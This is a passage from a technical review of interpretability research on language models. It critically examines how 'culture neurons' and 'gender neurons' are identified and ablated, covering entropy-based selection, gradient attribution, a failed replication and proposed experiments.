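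The subtraction could easily miss many language neurons because it removes only those with entropy below a cut-off. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of tokens in Persian Wikipedia and 10% in each of the other five languages, which gives an entropy of 1.42. On MUREL it fires on 60% of tokens in Persian and 9% in each of the others, which gives an entropy of 1.37. If the cut-off is 1.40 for both corpora, the neuron counts as a culture neuron but not as a language neuron. It would therefore count as "pure", even though it fires six times as often on Persian Wikipedia as on Wikipedia in any of the other languages. A neuron that fires slightly too rarely on Wikipedia to pass the activity filter also can't count as a language neuron, however much more often it fires on Persian than on other languages.

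To estimate how many neurons would remain after the subtraction if culture played no part, researchers could compare Wikipedia with another corpus in the same six languages, such as software manuals, and count the "pure manual neurons". Script experiments by Verma and colleagues give some reason to expect a large number. Rewriting a text in Latin letters typically replaced more than half of the selected neurons, although it changed neither the language nor the culture. An overlap of 43.3% between culture and language neurons is therefore weak evidence that the rest are cultural.

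Wikipedia and MUREL also differ in genre. Encyclopedia articles rarely address the reader, so the informal German "du" (you) is much more common in dialogue than on Wikipedia. A neuron that responds to "du" could therefore be classified as a pure German culture neuron. Such a neuron is arguably cultural, since the use of "du" follows social rules, but it would hardly be independent of the German language. The same applies to neurons that respond to slang or dialect, which Namazifard and Galke deliberately included. Their German sources include Swiss German.

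Genre varies between the cultures in MUREL too. The sources include classical Chinese poetry, German fairy tales and a collection of Danish idioms. If one culture's part of the corpus contains more verse than the others, a neuron that responds to verse may look like a neuron for that culture.

Some of the texts have little cultural content. The researchers turned survey questions into statements such as "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" (family is important in my life). People in all six cultures could agree with this statement, which is German only in its language.

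The subtraction can also remove too much. Persian Wikipedia presumably covers Iranian towns, poets and politicians extensively, so some neurons that respond to Iranian subjects will be in the language set. The share of pure neurons is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share that respond to culture independently of language. The effect of removing the pure neurons is also uncertain, since Yamamoto and colleagues found little effect when they repeated the procedure on an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-12b.

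### Why no neuron belongs to every culture

Namazifard and Galke found no neuron in all six cultures' pure sets. The selection rule makes this result almost inevitable, but they take it as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific.

Their written definition of $\mathbb{C}_m$ contains only the entropy cut-off, which alone would give every culture the same neurons. Since the neuron counts differ between cultures, they presumably followed Tang and colleagues and assigned each selected neuron to the cultures for which its activation probability passes the activity threshold.

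Suppose that threshold is 0.5, which is close to the values other studies report. A neuron in all six sets must then fire on at least half of the tokens in every culture. Its entropy is lowest if it fires on every token for two cultures and on exactly half for the other four:

$$H_{\min} = -2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4}\ln\tfrac{1}{4} - 4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{8}\ln\tfrac{1}{8} \approx 1.73$$

The maximum for six cultures is $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$. A shared neuron would therefore have to be among the most selective 1% while being almost as unselective as possible, so the empty intersection is little evidence about the model. Yamamoto and colleagues used a gradient-based score that doesn't penalise neurons for mattering to every culture, and they found neurons that contribute across cultures.

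### Keeping the language fixed

A simpler approach is to ask about every culture in the same language, so that the language effect $\lambda$ is constant and can't produce a difference between cultures. Zhao and colleagues did this with English translations, and Yamamoto and colleagues used English multiple-choice questions to find their neurons.

A neuron can seem tied to a culture when it only responds to the country's name, because a question about Iran usually contains the word "Iran". To find such neurons, Yamamoto and colleagues wrote short passages, each with a question whose answer is a country. In one, Matthew applies for internships in two countries, hears back from one and works there over the summer. The question asks which country he went to. The model has to keep track of the country's name to answer, but doesn't need to know anything about the country. They then excluded the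 neurons that contributed most to answering these questions. This doesn't exclude neurons that respond to other clues, such as the name of a city or currency.

Arif and colleagues looked for differences between countries in the residual stream. They averaged a model's internal vectors over all the situations for each country, then measured the distances between the averages. For the 43 countries that the World Values Survey covers, countries with similar survey answers tended to have similar averages. The correlations were 0.34 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.28 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.52 in Qwen-3.5-27B.

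The language of the prompt can't explain this, since it doesn't change with the country. But each country has its own set of situations, so two countries might have similar vectors because their situations cover similar topics. Comparing the vectors for the same situation with only the country's name changed would rule that out.

Fixing the language at English also limits a study to detecting neurons that matter in English. If a model uses other neurons when someone asks about Iran in Persian, the study will miss them.

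### Crossing language with culture

In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) varied both the language of a question and the culture it was about. They started from BLEnD's everyday questions. For example, they asked when children start preschool in the United States and in China, and put each question in both English and Chinese. They tested eight models in seven languages, always pairing English with one other language and the United States with one other country or region.

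Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, scored 83 on American questions in English and 82 in Chinese. On Chinese questions it scored 70 in English and 76 in Chinese. Switching to Chinese therefore helped 7 points more when the question was about China:

$$(76-70)-(82-83)=7$$

This difference isolates the combination of language and culture. It corresponds to $\gamma$ in the earlier formula, but is measured on answers instead of neurons. A model that was only better at Chinese would have improved on both sets of questions.

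Ying and colleagues call the advantage of matching the language to the culture "Cultural-Linguistic Synergy". Averaged over the eight models, scores on questions about China were 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and scores on questions about Indonesia were 15.7 points higher in Indonesian. Scores on questions about Iran were 0.95 points lower in Persian, which they attribute to models such as Bloomz-7B that had little or no Persian training data. Some of the gains may come from grading, because a short answer naming a local dish is probably easier to match with the reference answers in the local language.

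They then looked for an explanation in the neurons of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each question $q$, they took the five most active neurons in every layer during the model's response and called them key neurons. The share of key neurons that appeared when the question was in language $i$, but not when it was in English, is

$$p = \frac{|N_{q,i} \setminus N_{q,\text{en}}|}{|N_{q,i}|}$$

The paper calls key neurons that didn't appear in English "specialised". For questions about the culture that matches each language, they made up an average of 57% of Llama-3-8B's key neurons over the six non-English languages, and 66% of Qwen's. Llama has 32 layers and therefore at most 160 key neurons per question, so 57% is at most about 91 neurons.

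Most of this reflects a response in another language. Comparing cultures is more informative. When a model showed the synergy, the share was generally higher for the matching culture than for the United States. This held for Chinese, Indonesian, Persian and Korean in Llama, and for Chinese and Korean in Qwen. Where there was no synergy, as with Sundanese in both models and Persian in Qwen, the share was lower for the matching culture. Spanish didn't fit the pattern, possibly because it resembles English.

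Ying and colleagues suggest that the specialised neurons let the model use knowledge it can't fully access in English. The wording of the answers could also explain the pattern. A Chinese answer about American sport may contain "NBA", like the English answer, while a Chinese answer about Chinese food will be in characters that the English answer lacks. The two answers about food would probably share fewer key neurons even if the model drew on the same knowledge for both.

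Switching off key neurons sharply reduced performance on English questions about the United States but barely changed performance on a set of science questions. This test was used to choose the number of key neurons, five per layer. It doesn't show whether the neurons specialised for Chinese cause the improvement in answers about China.

They also compared Llama-3-8B with its more multilingual successor, Llama-3.1-8B, where the average share was 67%. They propose using the share to track multilingual ability during training. In another test, on English questions about different cultures, the total number of key neurons correlated with performance at 0.95. That total counts every neuron that was key for at least one question, so it will grow when a model's answers are more varied. A model that gives the same vague reply to many questions about West Java would have a low score and few key neurons,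 but the small number of key neurons wouldn't be the cause of the low score.

In *Language over Content*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) crossed seven countries with those countries' language varieties, using 50 BLEnD questions and the small model Gemma 2 2B. They traced paths through learned features rather than neurons. They obtained these features with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP block with only a few features active at a time. They then measured how much the paths for two versions of a question overlapped, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

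The overlap averaged about 0.25 between questions about different countries in the same language, but only 0.01 to 0.03 between questions about the same country in unrelated languages. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model organises cultural knowledge mainly by language.

Their figures suggest that name length, rather than culture, may explain the overlap between countries. For questions in American English, the seven countries split into two groups. South Korea, North Korea, the US and the UK overlap with one another by 0.30 to 0.56, and Spain, Mexico and China by 0.43 to 0.54. No overlap between the groups is above 0.19. It is hard to think of a cultural reason to group China with Spain and Mexico, but all three names are one word long, while those in the other group are two words long, counting "the". Spain, Mexico and China also form a group when the questions are in Spanish, where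 their names are again single words.

A longer name shifts every later word by one position, and the comparison may treat the same feature at a different position as a different step in the path. If so, translations would have almost no overlap regardless of how the model processed them, because they differ in length and word order. The low overlap between languages would then be poor evidence that the model stores cultural knowledge separately for each language.

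*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that models partly separate culture from language. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green, the usual colour in Japan, when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The model had the local fact, but asking in Japanese wasn't enough to bring it out.

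The researchers tested this more widely with Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Models usually gave the locally appropriate answer at least 10 percentage points more often when the question was in English and named the country ("I live in Turkey") than when it was in the local language and named no country. The gap was 35 points for Gemma2-9b and 22 for Gemma2-27b. Weaker ability in the local language could account for some of it. But the gap shrank sharply when the researchers added one local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a city, so the main problem was that the models didn't infer the culture from the language alone.

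Veselovsky and colleagues also averaged Gemma2-9b's internal vectors over prompts with cultural context and over prompts without it, then added the difference between the two averages to the residual stream while the model answered. This shifted its answers towards the chosen culture. The added vector also worked in other languages, and one derived from questions about people's names worked on questions about cities. Choosing between an American name and a local one is a narrow test of culture, but because the effect carries over between languages, it is hard to attribute to any one language. The method changes the whole vector, however, so it doesn't show that any single neuron represents a culture.

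## Neurons that respond to culture and neurons that affect the answer

A neuron might fire whenever a question mentions Nowruz, the Iranian new year, without helping the model answer. For example, its output vector might only make a comma more likely. Activation scores such as CAPE can't distinguish such a neuron from one that raises the probability of the right answer.

A model's activations often contain cultural information that doesn't show up in its answers. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) tested 18 models with sentences about 270 figures from ten mythologies. Probes identified the culture a name belonged to from the models' activations 79% of the time on average. When asked for the name itself, such as that of the Finnish sky god, the models were right 26% of the time. The tasks aren't equally hard, since the probes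 worked on sentences that already contained the name. But when the models only had to pick the name from a list of ten, they were right 67% of the time.

CULNIG, which Yamamoto and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, finds neurons that affect the answer by using gradients to estimate the effect of zeroing each neuron. This took at most four hours per model. Zeroing each neuron in turn would be impractical for gemma-3-12b, which has about 1.1 million neurons under their broad definition. CULNIG and CAPE select neurons in different layers.

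### Activation times gradient

Let $P(u)$ be the probability that the model gives the correct answer when a neuron's activation at one token is $u$. If the actual activation is $\bar u$, zeroing the neuron there lowers the probability by $P(\bar u) - P(0)$. A first-order Taylor expansion around $\bar u$ approximates $P$ by a straight line:

$$P(0) \approx P(\bar u) - \bar u\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial \bar u}$$

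Rearranging gives the attribution score:

$$s = \bar u\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial \bar u} \approx P(\bar u) - P(0)$$

A positive score suggests that the neuron helps. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all neurons at all tokens.

The score also takes account of the up-projection $v_n$, which activation counts leave out. If the activation is the gate's output $g_n$, and $h$ is the residual stream vector that the neuron adds to, the chain rule gives

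$$s = g_n v_n \left(w_n^{\text{out}} \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial h}\right)$$

The neuron adds $g_n v_n w_n^{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, and the gradient estimates how much that addition helps. If $v_n$ is negative, the score correctly changes sign.

Suppose, for example, that the answer's probability is $P = \sigma(0.5u)$ and the neuron's activation is 2. Then $P$ is 0.731 and the gradient is 0.5 × 0.731 × 0.269, or 0.098, so the score is about 0.20. Zeroing the neuron would lower the probability from 0.731 to 0.5, a loss of 0.23, so the estimate is slightly low but usable.

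If the neuron has a much stronger effect, with $P = \sigma(3u)$, the probability is 0.998, where the curve is almost flat, and the score is only 0.015. Zeroing the neuron would still lower the probability to 0.5, so the estimate is more than 30 times too small. The method is therefore least reliable for neurons that make the model almost certain. Dai and colleagues reduced this problem with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over steps between zero and the actual activation but require more computation.

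Averaging doesn't help when neurons are redundant. Suppose two neurons each contribute 3 to the input of $\sigma$. Zeroing one lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.953, and zeroing both lowers it to 0.5. The separate losses add up to 0.09, but the joint loss is 0.50. Researchers who score neurons one at a time and then zero thousands together can't predict the joint loss by adding up the scores.

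*Darkness Visible* (2026) repeats Dai and colleagues' method on 20 prompts, in one layer of a different model. Zeroing the 20 top-scoring neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the target word by an average of 8.0 percentage points, instead of lowering it. Many of the neurons scored highly for nearly every prompt, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". The paper argues that these neurons direct the flow of information and push the model towards function words, rather than store facts. The test was small, but it shows why researchers still need to ablate the neurons that an attribution score selects.

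### How CULNIG selects neurons

Yamamoto and colleagues started from the English multiple-choice questions in BLEnD. One asks for a common snack for preschool children in the UK, with cookie, egg, fruit and jelly as the options. They used questions about food, work and sport (12,701 items) to find neurons, and kept those about education, family and holidays (10,331 items) for testing. The items include versions of the same question with different options.

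For each item, they computed every neuron's score at every token and kept the highest. They then added up each neuron's scores over all items, weighting each score by $P$, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, because they reasoned that confident answers carry more reliable information. However, the gradient of $P$ is proportional to $P(1-P)$, so other things being equal, an item's influence is proportional to $P^2(1-P)$. This is greatest when $P$ is two-thirds, and an item with $P = 0.99$ has about a fifteenth of that influence.

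The next step excludes neurons that help with multiple-choice questions in general. The researchers deleted the question from each item, leaving the options and the instructions on how to answer, then scored the neurons again and subtracted these scores from the original ones. They kept the top 1% of MLP neurons and the top 0.2% of attention neurons. When they skipped the subtraction for gemma-3-12b, they selected fewer neurons, but zeroing them reduced performance on general language tests more.

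Finally, they removed neurons that mainly carry country names. They scored every neuron on CountryRC, their set of short passages like the one about Matthew's internship, and excluded the top 1%. Without this filter, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on held-out CountryRC problems from 100% to 0% in Llama-3.1-8B and to 0.13% in phi-4. With the filter, accuracy was 96% in Llama and 100% in phi-4. The problems have four options, so a model missing only the country information should still get about a quarter right. The filter therefore probably also removed neurons that these two models need to give a usable answer. It made little difference in the other four models.

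Yamamoto and colleagues call the remaining neurons culture-general. To find neurons for a single country $c$, they used only that country's items, started from the top 0.3%, applied the same controls and compared the neuron's score with its scores for all 16 countries and regions:

$$z^{(c)} = \frac{s^{(c)} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's 16 scores. They removed neurons with $z^{(c)}$ below 0.5, which is a lenient cut-off. A neuron whose scores followed a normal distribution would pass it for about five of the 16 countries, so the method itself produces some sharing of neurons between countries.

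### The highest token score works better than the average

Keeping only a neuron's highest score across tokens departs from the derivation. Ablation zeroes the neuron at every token, so the first-order estimate of its effect is the sum of its scores over all tokens. If a neuron scores 0.02 at one token and −0.03 at another, it appears to help when only the highest score is kept, but zeroing it at both should raise the probability of the right answer by about 0.01.

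Yamamoto and colleagues tried averaging each neuron's score over tokens, which should be closer to the true effect, but this worked much worse than taking the highest score. In gemma-3-12b, zeroing the neurons with the highest maximum scores lowered BLEnD accuracy from 64.2% to 37.9%, while zeroing those with the highest average scores lowered it only to 59.5%. Zeroing neurons chosen by a third score, which multiplies each neuron's input weights by their gradients, lowered accuracy to 56.5%. This third score is less independent of the average than it looks, because for a neuron read before the activation function, multiplying weights by gradients gives the same sum over tokens.

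The researchers suggest that only some tokens carry cultural information, so averaging hides the ones that matter. Errors in the linear estimate may also accumulate over dozens of tokens. In either case, the Taylor expansion justifies the score at a single token but doesn't explain why the complete method works, and the evidence that it does work comes from ablation.

### Results on six models

The culture-general neurons made up 0.65% to 0.82% of all neurons, depending on the model. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the intact model, with the culture-general neurons zeroed, and with an equal number of random neurons zeroed (averaged over ten draws). CulturalBench covers 45 countries, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and QNLI tests whether a model can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question. Random guessing would give 25% on BLEnD and CulturalBench, 20% on CommonsenseQA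 and 50% on QNLI.

| Model | BLEnD | CulturalBench | CommonsenseQA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b | 64.2 / 37.9 / 63.6 | 78.1 / 62.0 / 77.3 | 79.7 / 75.1 / 79.2 | 75.4 / 72.8 / 75.5 |
| gemma-3-27b | 61.4 / 40.0 / 62.2 | 81.3 / 69.8 / 78.3 | 80.9 / 79.3 / 78.4 | 91.4 / 90.8 / 87.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.0 / 35.8 / 65.5 | 76.9 / 57.1 / 76.0 | 81.8 / 75.2 / 80.9 | 71.3 / 76.2 / 71.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 / 32.2 / 57.8 | 70.5 / 36.9 / 67.3 | 76.7 / 52.0 / 72.8 | 64.4 / 48.6 / 55.8 |
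| phi-4 | 63.9 / 35.1 / 63.3 | 78.3 / 57.7 / 76.9 | 80.4 / 70.6 / 78.9 | 89.2 / 85.8 / 87.0 |
| Falcon3-10B | 58.0 / 35.5 / 57.6 | 71.7 / 56.8 / 71.1 | 79.7 / 71.9 / 78.9 | 74.6 / 70.3 / 74.2 |

The method worked well on Gemma-3-12b. The model's accuracy on BLEnD fell by 26 points, even though the test covered different subjects from the questions used to find the neurons. Its score on QNLI fell by 2.6 points, and its score on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same, rose from 78.0% to 78.7%. The model lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing on BLEnD and 30% of its advantage on CulturalBench. The neurons evidently matter beyond BLEnD, but part of the large drop on BLEnD may reflect something peculiar to its questions.

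The evidence is much weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 25 points on CommonsenseQA and fell to chance on QNLI. Random neurons also did more harm in Llama than in most other models, but they lowered its CommonsenseQA score by only 4 points. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that CommonsenseQA includes some cultural questions, such as one about the island country where ferrets are popular. A few such questions could explain gemma-3-12b's loss of 5 points, but hardly Llama's loss of 25. In Llama, the procedure seems to have selected neurons needed for answering questions in general.

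The comparison tests also leave open whether these neurons are specific to culture or help the model recall facts in general. QNLI and MRPC provide everything the model needs in the prompt. CommonsenseQA is the only comparison test that depends on stored knowledge, and five of the six models did significantly worse on it with these neurons zeroed than with random neurons zeroed. Testing the models on questions about chemistry or astronomy would show whether the neurons matter for knowledge unrelated to any culture.

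For gemma-3-27b, accuracy on CulturalBench varied between random draws of neurons with a standard deviation of 7 points, so the drop to 69.8% isn't statistically significant. Some draws may have included a few neurons essential to the whole model, like those that Ji and colleagues found.

### Other languages, etiquette and values

Zeroing the neurons also lowered accuracy when the researchers asked BLEnD questions in each country's language and let the models write their own answers. Accuracy fell from 51.1% to 42.8% in gemma-3-12b and from 43.9% to 20.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers zeroed random neurons instead, it fell only to 49.1% and 39.4%. Since the researchers found the neurons using English questions, this is evidence that the models rely on some of the same neurons across languages.

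On NormAd, a test of etiquette in different countries, gemma-3-12b's score fell from 58.5% to 52.0%. Zeroing the neurons significantly worsened predictions of World Values Survey answers in three models, but slightly improved them in phi-4 and Falcon3-10B.

Yamamoto and colleagues also ran the procedure on gemma-3-12b with NormAd instead of BLEnD, using half the NormAd items to find neurons and the rest for testing. The two selections had about 8,000 neurons each but shared 1,347. Zeroing the neurons selected only with NormAd lowered accuracy by 4.9 points on etiquette and 2.0 points on BLEnD. These results show some separation between cultural knowledge and values, although the researchers suggest that both depend on the same neurons and can't be separated.

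In the same experiment, zeroing the shared neurons lowered BLEnD accuracy by 9.0 points, and zeroing the neurons selected only with BLEnD lowered it by 12.8. Zeroing both sets together lowered it by 26.3 points, more than the 21.8 expected if the effects were additive. The model may have partly compensated for the loss of either set by relying on the other.

### Neurons for single countries

The researchers selected neurons for eight countries and tested the models on BLEnD questions about all 16 countries and regions. They ranked the countries and regions by how far accuracy fell, with 1 for the largest drop, and averaged the ranks over the six models. Each set of neurons had the lowest average rank for its own country. This rank was 1.0 for China and South Korea and 1.17 for Mexico, but 3.5 for Iran.

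Zeroing the Mexican neurons also harmed answers about other countries, most of all Spain, which had an average rank of 3.83. Yamamoto and colleagues take this as evidence that historically related cultures share neurons. But Indonesia came next at 4.00, and zeroing the Chinese neurons gave Spain a rank of 3.67. Spain's rank averaged 5.8 across the seven sets of neurons selected for other countries, so answers about Spain seem easy to disrupt whichever neurons are zeroed.

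The effect of the Spanish neurons on Mexico is better evidence. They gave Mexico a rank of 4.33, lower than any other country's neurons did, and Mexico's average over the seven other sets was about 8. The clearest spillover was from Indonesia to West Java (rank 2.00), which isn't surprising because West Java is a province of Indonesia. On NormAd, the researchers found no clear pattern linking a country's neurons to its own etiquette.

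Zeroing one country's neurons sometimes lowered accuracy for every country, as happened with the Indonesian neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on BLEnD. The researchers acknowledge that such neurons may be important for the task itself.

### What the top neurons contribute to

If a neuron signalled only that a question was about culture, it should help on most cultural questions. The researchers tested this using scores on individual questions that gemma-3-12b answered correctly with a probability above 0.5. The top culture-general neuron, a query coordinate in an attention layer, had a positive score on only 29% of them, and those questions came from many countries and subjects. The top Iranian neuron had a positive score on 38% of the Iranian questions, and it also scored highly on some questions about neighbouring Azerbaijan.

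Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode particular pieces of knowledge. Their results make it unlikely that these neurons carry a general "this is about culture" signal, but a mixture of unrelated functions would produce similar results. A neuron's score on a question is its highest score over all tokens, so if the score isn't positive, the neuron didn't seem to help at any token. It would be surprising for this to happen on 71% of questions. Some of these scores may have rounded to zero, because gradients are very small when a model is confident.

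The researchers also tried to use the neurons' locations to protect cultural knowledge during training. They trained gemma-3-12b on QNLI or MRPC while updating only about a tenth of its parameters. In one version, they updated the seven MLP blocks with the most culture-general neurons, all between layers 7 and 14 of 48. In the other, they updated modules with no such neurons, mostly attention modules and two late MLP blocks. Both versions improved on the task they were trained for, but accuracy on BLEnD and CulturalBench fell in the first version and hardly changed in the second.

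The difference between the two versions depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Neither version lost much cultural knowledge at a third of the original rate, while both did at a higher rate. The comparison also can't show that the culture neurons caused the difference, because the two versions changed different kinds of modules at different depths. Training any middle MLP blocks might make a model forget facts of all kinds. A fairer comparison would use MLP blocks at similar depths with fewer culture neurons, and would also test knowledge unrelated to culture.

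### The failed replication

CULNIG's culture-general neurons are mostly in the MLP blocks of shallow to middle layers in all six models. In gemma-3-12b, layer 13 has the most, with 785 in its MLP block. The neurons for single countries are in similar places. By contrast, Namazifard and Galke had found culture neurons mainly in the upper layers, and they kept this conclusion in the version they published in December 2025.

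Yamamoto and colleagues repeated CAPE on gemma-3-12b-it, following its released code, and report that they could not reproduce the results. The Chinese neurons they selected with CAPE were in deeper layers than those selected with CULNIG, much as one would expect from the original paper. But zeroing the "pure" culture neurons barely changed perplexity, whereas Namazifard and Galke had reported a large increase.

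One reason may be that few pure neurons remained for some cultures. Subtracting the language neurons left 60 of 412 for Danish and 80 of 477 for German. Across all six cultures, about half the neurons counted as pure, close to the original average, but two-thirds of the pure neurons were for Chinese. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the neurons selected from MUREL are really language neurons.

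They also zeroed the language neurons, the full culture sets and the pure sets while asking questions from BLEnD, CulturalBench and NormAd in English. None of these changes affected accuracy much. If the pure Persian neurons held knowledge of Iran independently of the Persian language, zeroing them should have harmed answers in English too. The result counts against the claim that CAPE isolates such knowledge, at least in this model.

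The replication wasn't exact. Namazifard and Galke used the pretrained version of gemma-3-12b, while Yamamoto and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version. Settings such as input length may also have differed. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply or a second replication.

### Why the layers differ

Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that the difference in layers could come from the outcome measure, since one team used perplexity and the other used accuracy. This could explain why the ablation results differ, but not why CAPE's neurons are in the upper layers, because CAPE selects them before anyone measures perplexity. CULNIG's selection does depend on the outcome, since its gradients are based on the probability of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Using gradients of the probability of ordinary text instead might select later neurons.

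They also suggest that activation scores and gradient scores select different neurons, but their own comparison of averages and maxima makes this less convincing as a full explanation of the difference in layers. When they averaged the gradient scores over tokens, the selection shifted to neurons in very shallow and very deep layers, although the model and the questions were the same. CAPE's activation probability is also an average over tokens, so averaging may explain much of the difference, whether or not the score uses gradients. The neurons selected by averaging had little effect on the answers, so their location may not reveal much about culture.

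Ignoring negative activations seems a less likely cause. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* takes them into account and still finds language neurons concentrated in the early and late layers, even more so than those selected with LAPE. The same might not hold for culture neurons.

A third suggestion is that CAPE's neurons respond to tokens typical of a culture's texts. This fits Tang and colleagues' suggestion that the first and last layers handle the differences between languages. A score that compares MUREL's texts in six languages should favour those layers, while CULNIG's questions are all in English. This explanation is plausible and compatible with the one about averaging, since tokens typical of a language appear throughout a text and so strongly affect an average.

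The depth at which neurons are found may also depend on which tokens researchers examine. *SCAN* (2026) traces how models recall facts and finds one peak in shallow layers, at the last token of the subject's name, and another in middle-to-deep layers, at the last token of the prompt. If the same holds for culture, CULNIG's highest token score may often come from the words that identify a dish or festival, where early layers matter most.

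Other experiments also locate cultural information at different depths. In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, the attention heads that connect a cultural item with an identity are in layers 7 to 16. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) lists learned features for Egyptian history and Italian cuisine in layers 10 to 12 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. Cultural information is therefore present well before the upper layers.

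Two studies used activation patching, which replaces a model's internal state on one prompt with its state on another. *YaPO* (2026) compared prompts with and without a named country and selected layer 15 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 28 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. In the mythology experiment, Chelombitko and colleagues swapped states between prompts about two cultures to see whether the model would then favour the other culture's name. Swapping worked best about nine-tenths of the way through the model's layers.

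The late peak is consistent with CULNIG, because a state copied from a late layer includes everything the earlier layers contributed. Patching shows by which layer the information has reached the position where the model produces its answer, but neurons many layers earlier may have retrieved it.

### An experiment to decide between the explanations

A researcher could use the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of gemma-3-12b and the same everyday questions about the six MUREL cultures, once in English and once in each culture's own language. Chemistry questions in all six languages would serve as a control. The researcher would score neurons by activation and by gradient, and combine the tokens in each case by averaging and by taking the highest value. The explanations predict different results:

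| Explanation for the difference | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Activation or gradient | Activation scores select late layers and gradient scores select middle layers, however the tokens are combined |
| Averaging over tokens | Averages select the first and last layers and maxima select middle layers, for both activations and gradients |
| Tokens typical of a language | Activation scores select late layers from texts in six languages, but not from English texts alone |
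| Instruction tuning | The same score selects different layers in the two versions of the model |

To find out which neurons matter, the researcher would then zero each selection in the early, middle and late layers separately, and do the same with equal numbers of random neurons from the same layers. Measuring both accuracy and perplexity would test the remaining explanation. Zeroing late neurons might raise perplexity on Persian text without affecting answers about Iran, while zeroing middle neurons might do the opposite. But if zeroing the middle neurons lowered accuracy on chemistry just as much, they would be neurons for recalling facts, not culture neurons.

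## Gender neurons: telling stereotype from fact

A model that continues "The sister laughed because" with "she" is using the meaning of "sister". If it continues "The nurse laughed because" with "she", it is relying on a stereotype, because the word "nurse" doesn't specify a gender. Researchers often call these factual and stereotypical gender, and those who try to reduce bias want to remove the stereotypical kind without harming the factual kind. A "gender neuron" could encode either or both.

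### Why comparing male and female texts isn't enough

Suppose a neuron changes the log-odds of "she" over "he" after a word $w$ by

$$c(w) = \alpha F(w) + \beta S(w)$$

where $F$ is the word's factual gender (+1 for "sister", −1 for "brother", 0 for "nurse") and $S$ is its stereotypical gender on the same scale. Texts about women usually contain more sisters than texts about men, and also more nurses. A comparison of the two therefore mixes $\alpha$ and $\beta$, much as Persian texts about Iran mix language and culture.

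Careful rewriting can have the same problem. For one of its datasets, *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) used a model to turn gendered sentences into neutral ones. The model's instructions gave the example of changing "emotional woman" to "sentimental person", which both removes the factual gender and tones down the stereotype.

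A contrast that works holds one of the two constant. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, put two kinds of word into the same sentence templates: 219 professions that have a stereotype but no factual gender, and 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". The professions isolate $\beta$. The pairs give a fair estimate of $\alpha$, although kings and queens have stereotypes too. To measure the two influences on a model's output, they used other words with a human rating for each kind of gender and fitted

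$$P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she}) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b_0$$

where $x_s$ is the stereotypical rating and $x_f$ the factual one. For Llama 3 8B, $a_s$ was 0.262 and $a_f$ was 0.333, so stereotypes influenced its pronouns almost as strongly as facts.

### Neurons that push towards "woman" or "man"

Several studies report that a few neurons control much of a model's gendered output. In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) traced two predictions in Llama-7B. After "The nurse is a", the model ranked "woman" 15th among all tokens and "man" 109th. After "The guard is a", it ranked "man" 4th and "woman" 189th. They looked for neurons that contributed to both predictions, either directly or by activating attention neurons in later layers.

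Some of these neurons can promote or suppress the same words, depending on the sign of their activation. One attention neuron in layer 18 promotes words such as "himself" and "gentleman". Its activation was 0.38 for the guard and −0.41 for the nurse. An MLP neuron in layer 20 promotes "herself", "mother" and "sister", and its activation was −0.03 for the guard and 1.09 for the nurse. Such a neuron could be just as useful after "The queen is a", but Yu and Ananiadou didn't test prompts of that kind.

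Their search also returned neurons that have little to do with gender. These "general neurons" are in the first few layers and respond to the marker that opens every text. Zeroing two of them lowered reading comprehension from 63.5% to 31.5% and arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%. The model then answered "3+5=" with 1, because the activation of a later neuron that promotes "eight" had dropped from 3.79 to 0.48. The two neurons stayed among the ten highest-scoring even after averaging over 1,000 gender prompts, since a neuron that matters for every prompt will score well on gender prompts too.

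Yu and Ananiadou therefore added two filters. They started from 150 candidate neurons, dropped those that matter mainly at the opening marker, then zeroed the rest one at a time and kept 50 that affected gender bias but not arithmetic. Zeroing these 50 in each of five models lowered accuracy on general tests by at most 2.5 points. The benefit was also small. The gap in how well the models predicted male and female versions of a sentence shrank by 6% to 19%, and scores on StereoSet, a bias benchmark, rose by between 0 and 3.1 points.

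The best StereoSet score for Llama-7B came from a model they had broken. An earlier selection method without the filters raised it from 58.5 to 70.4, compared with 61.6 for the new method. But it also lowered arithmetic to 2.0% and accuracy on school science questions from 70.7% to 25.4%, about what guessing among four options would give. StereoSet's combined score is supposed to prevent this, since it multiplies a measure of language ability by a measure of balance:

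$$\mathrm{ICAT} = \mathrm{LMS} \cdot \frac{\min(\mathrm{SS},\, 100 - \mathrm{SS})}{50}$$

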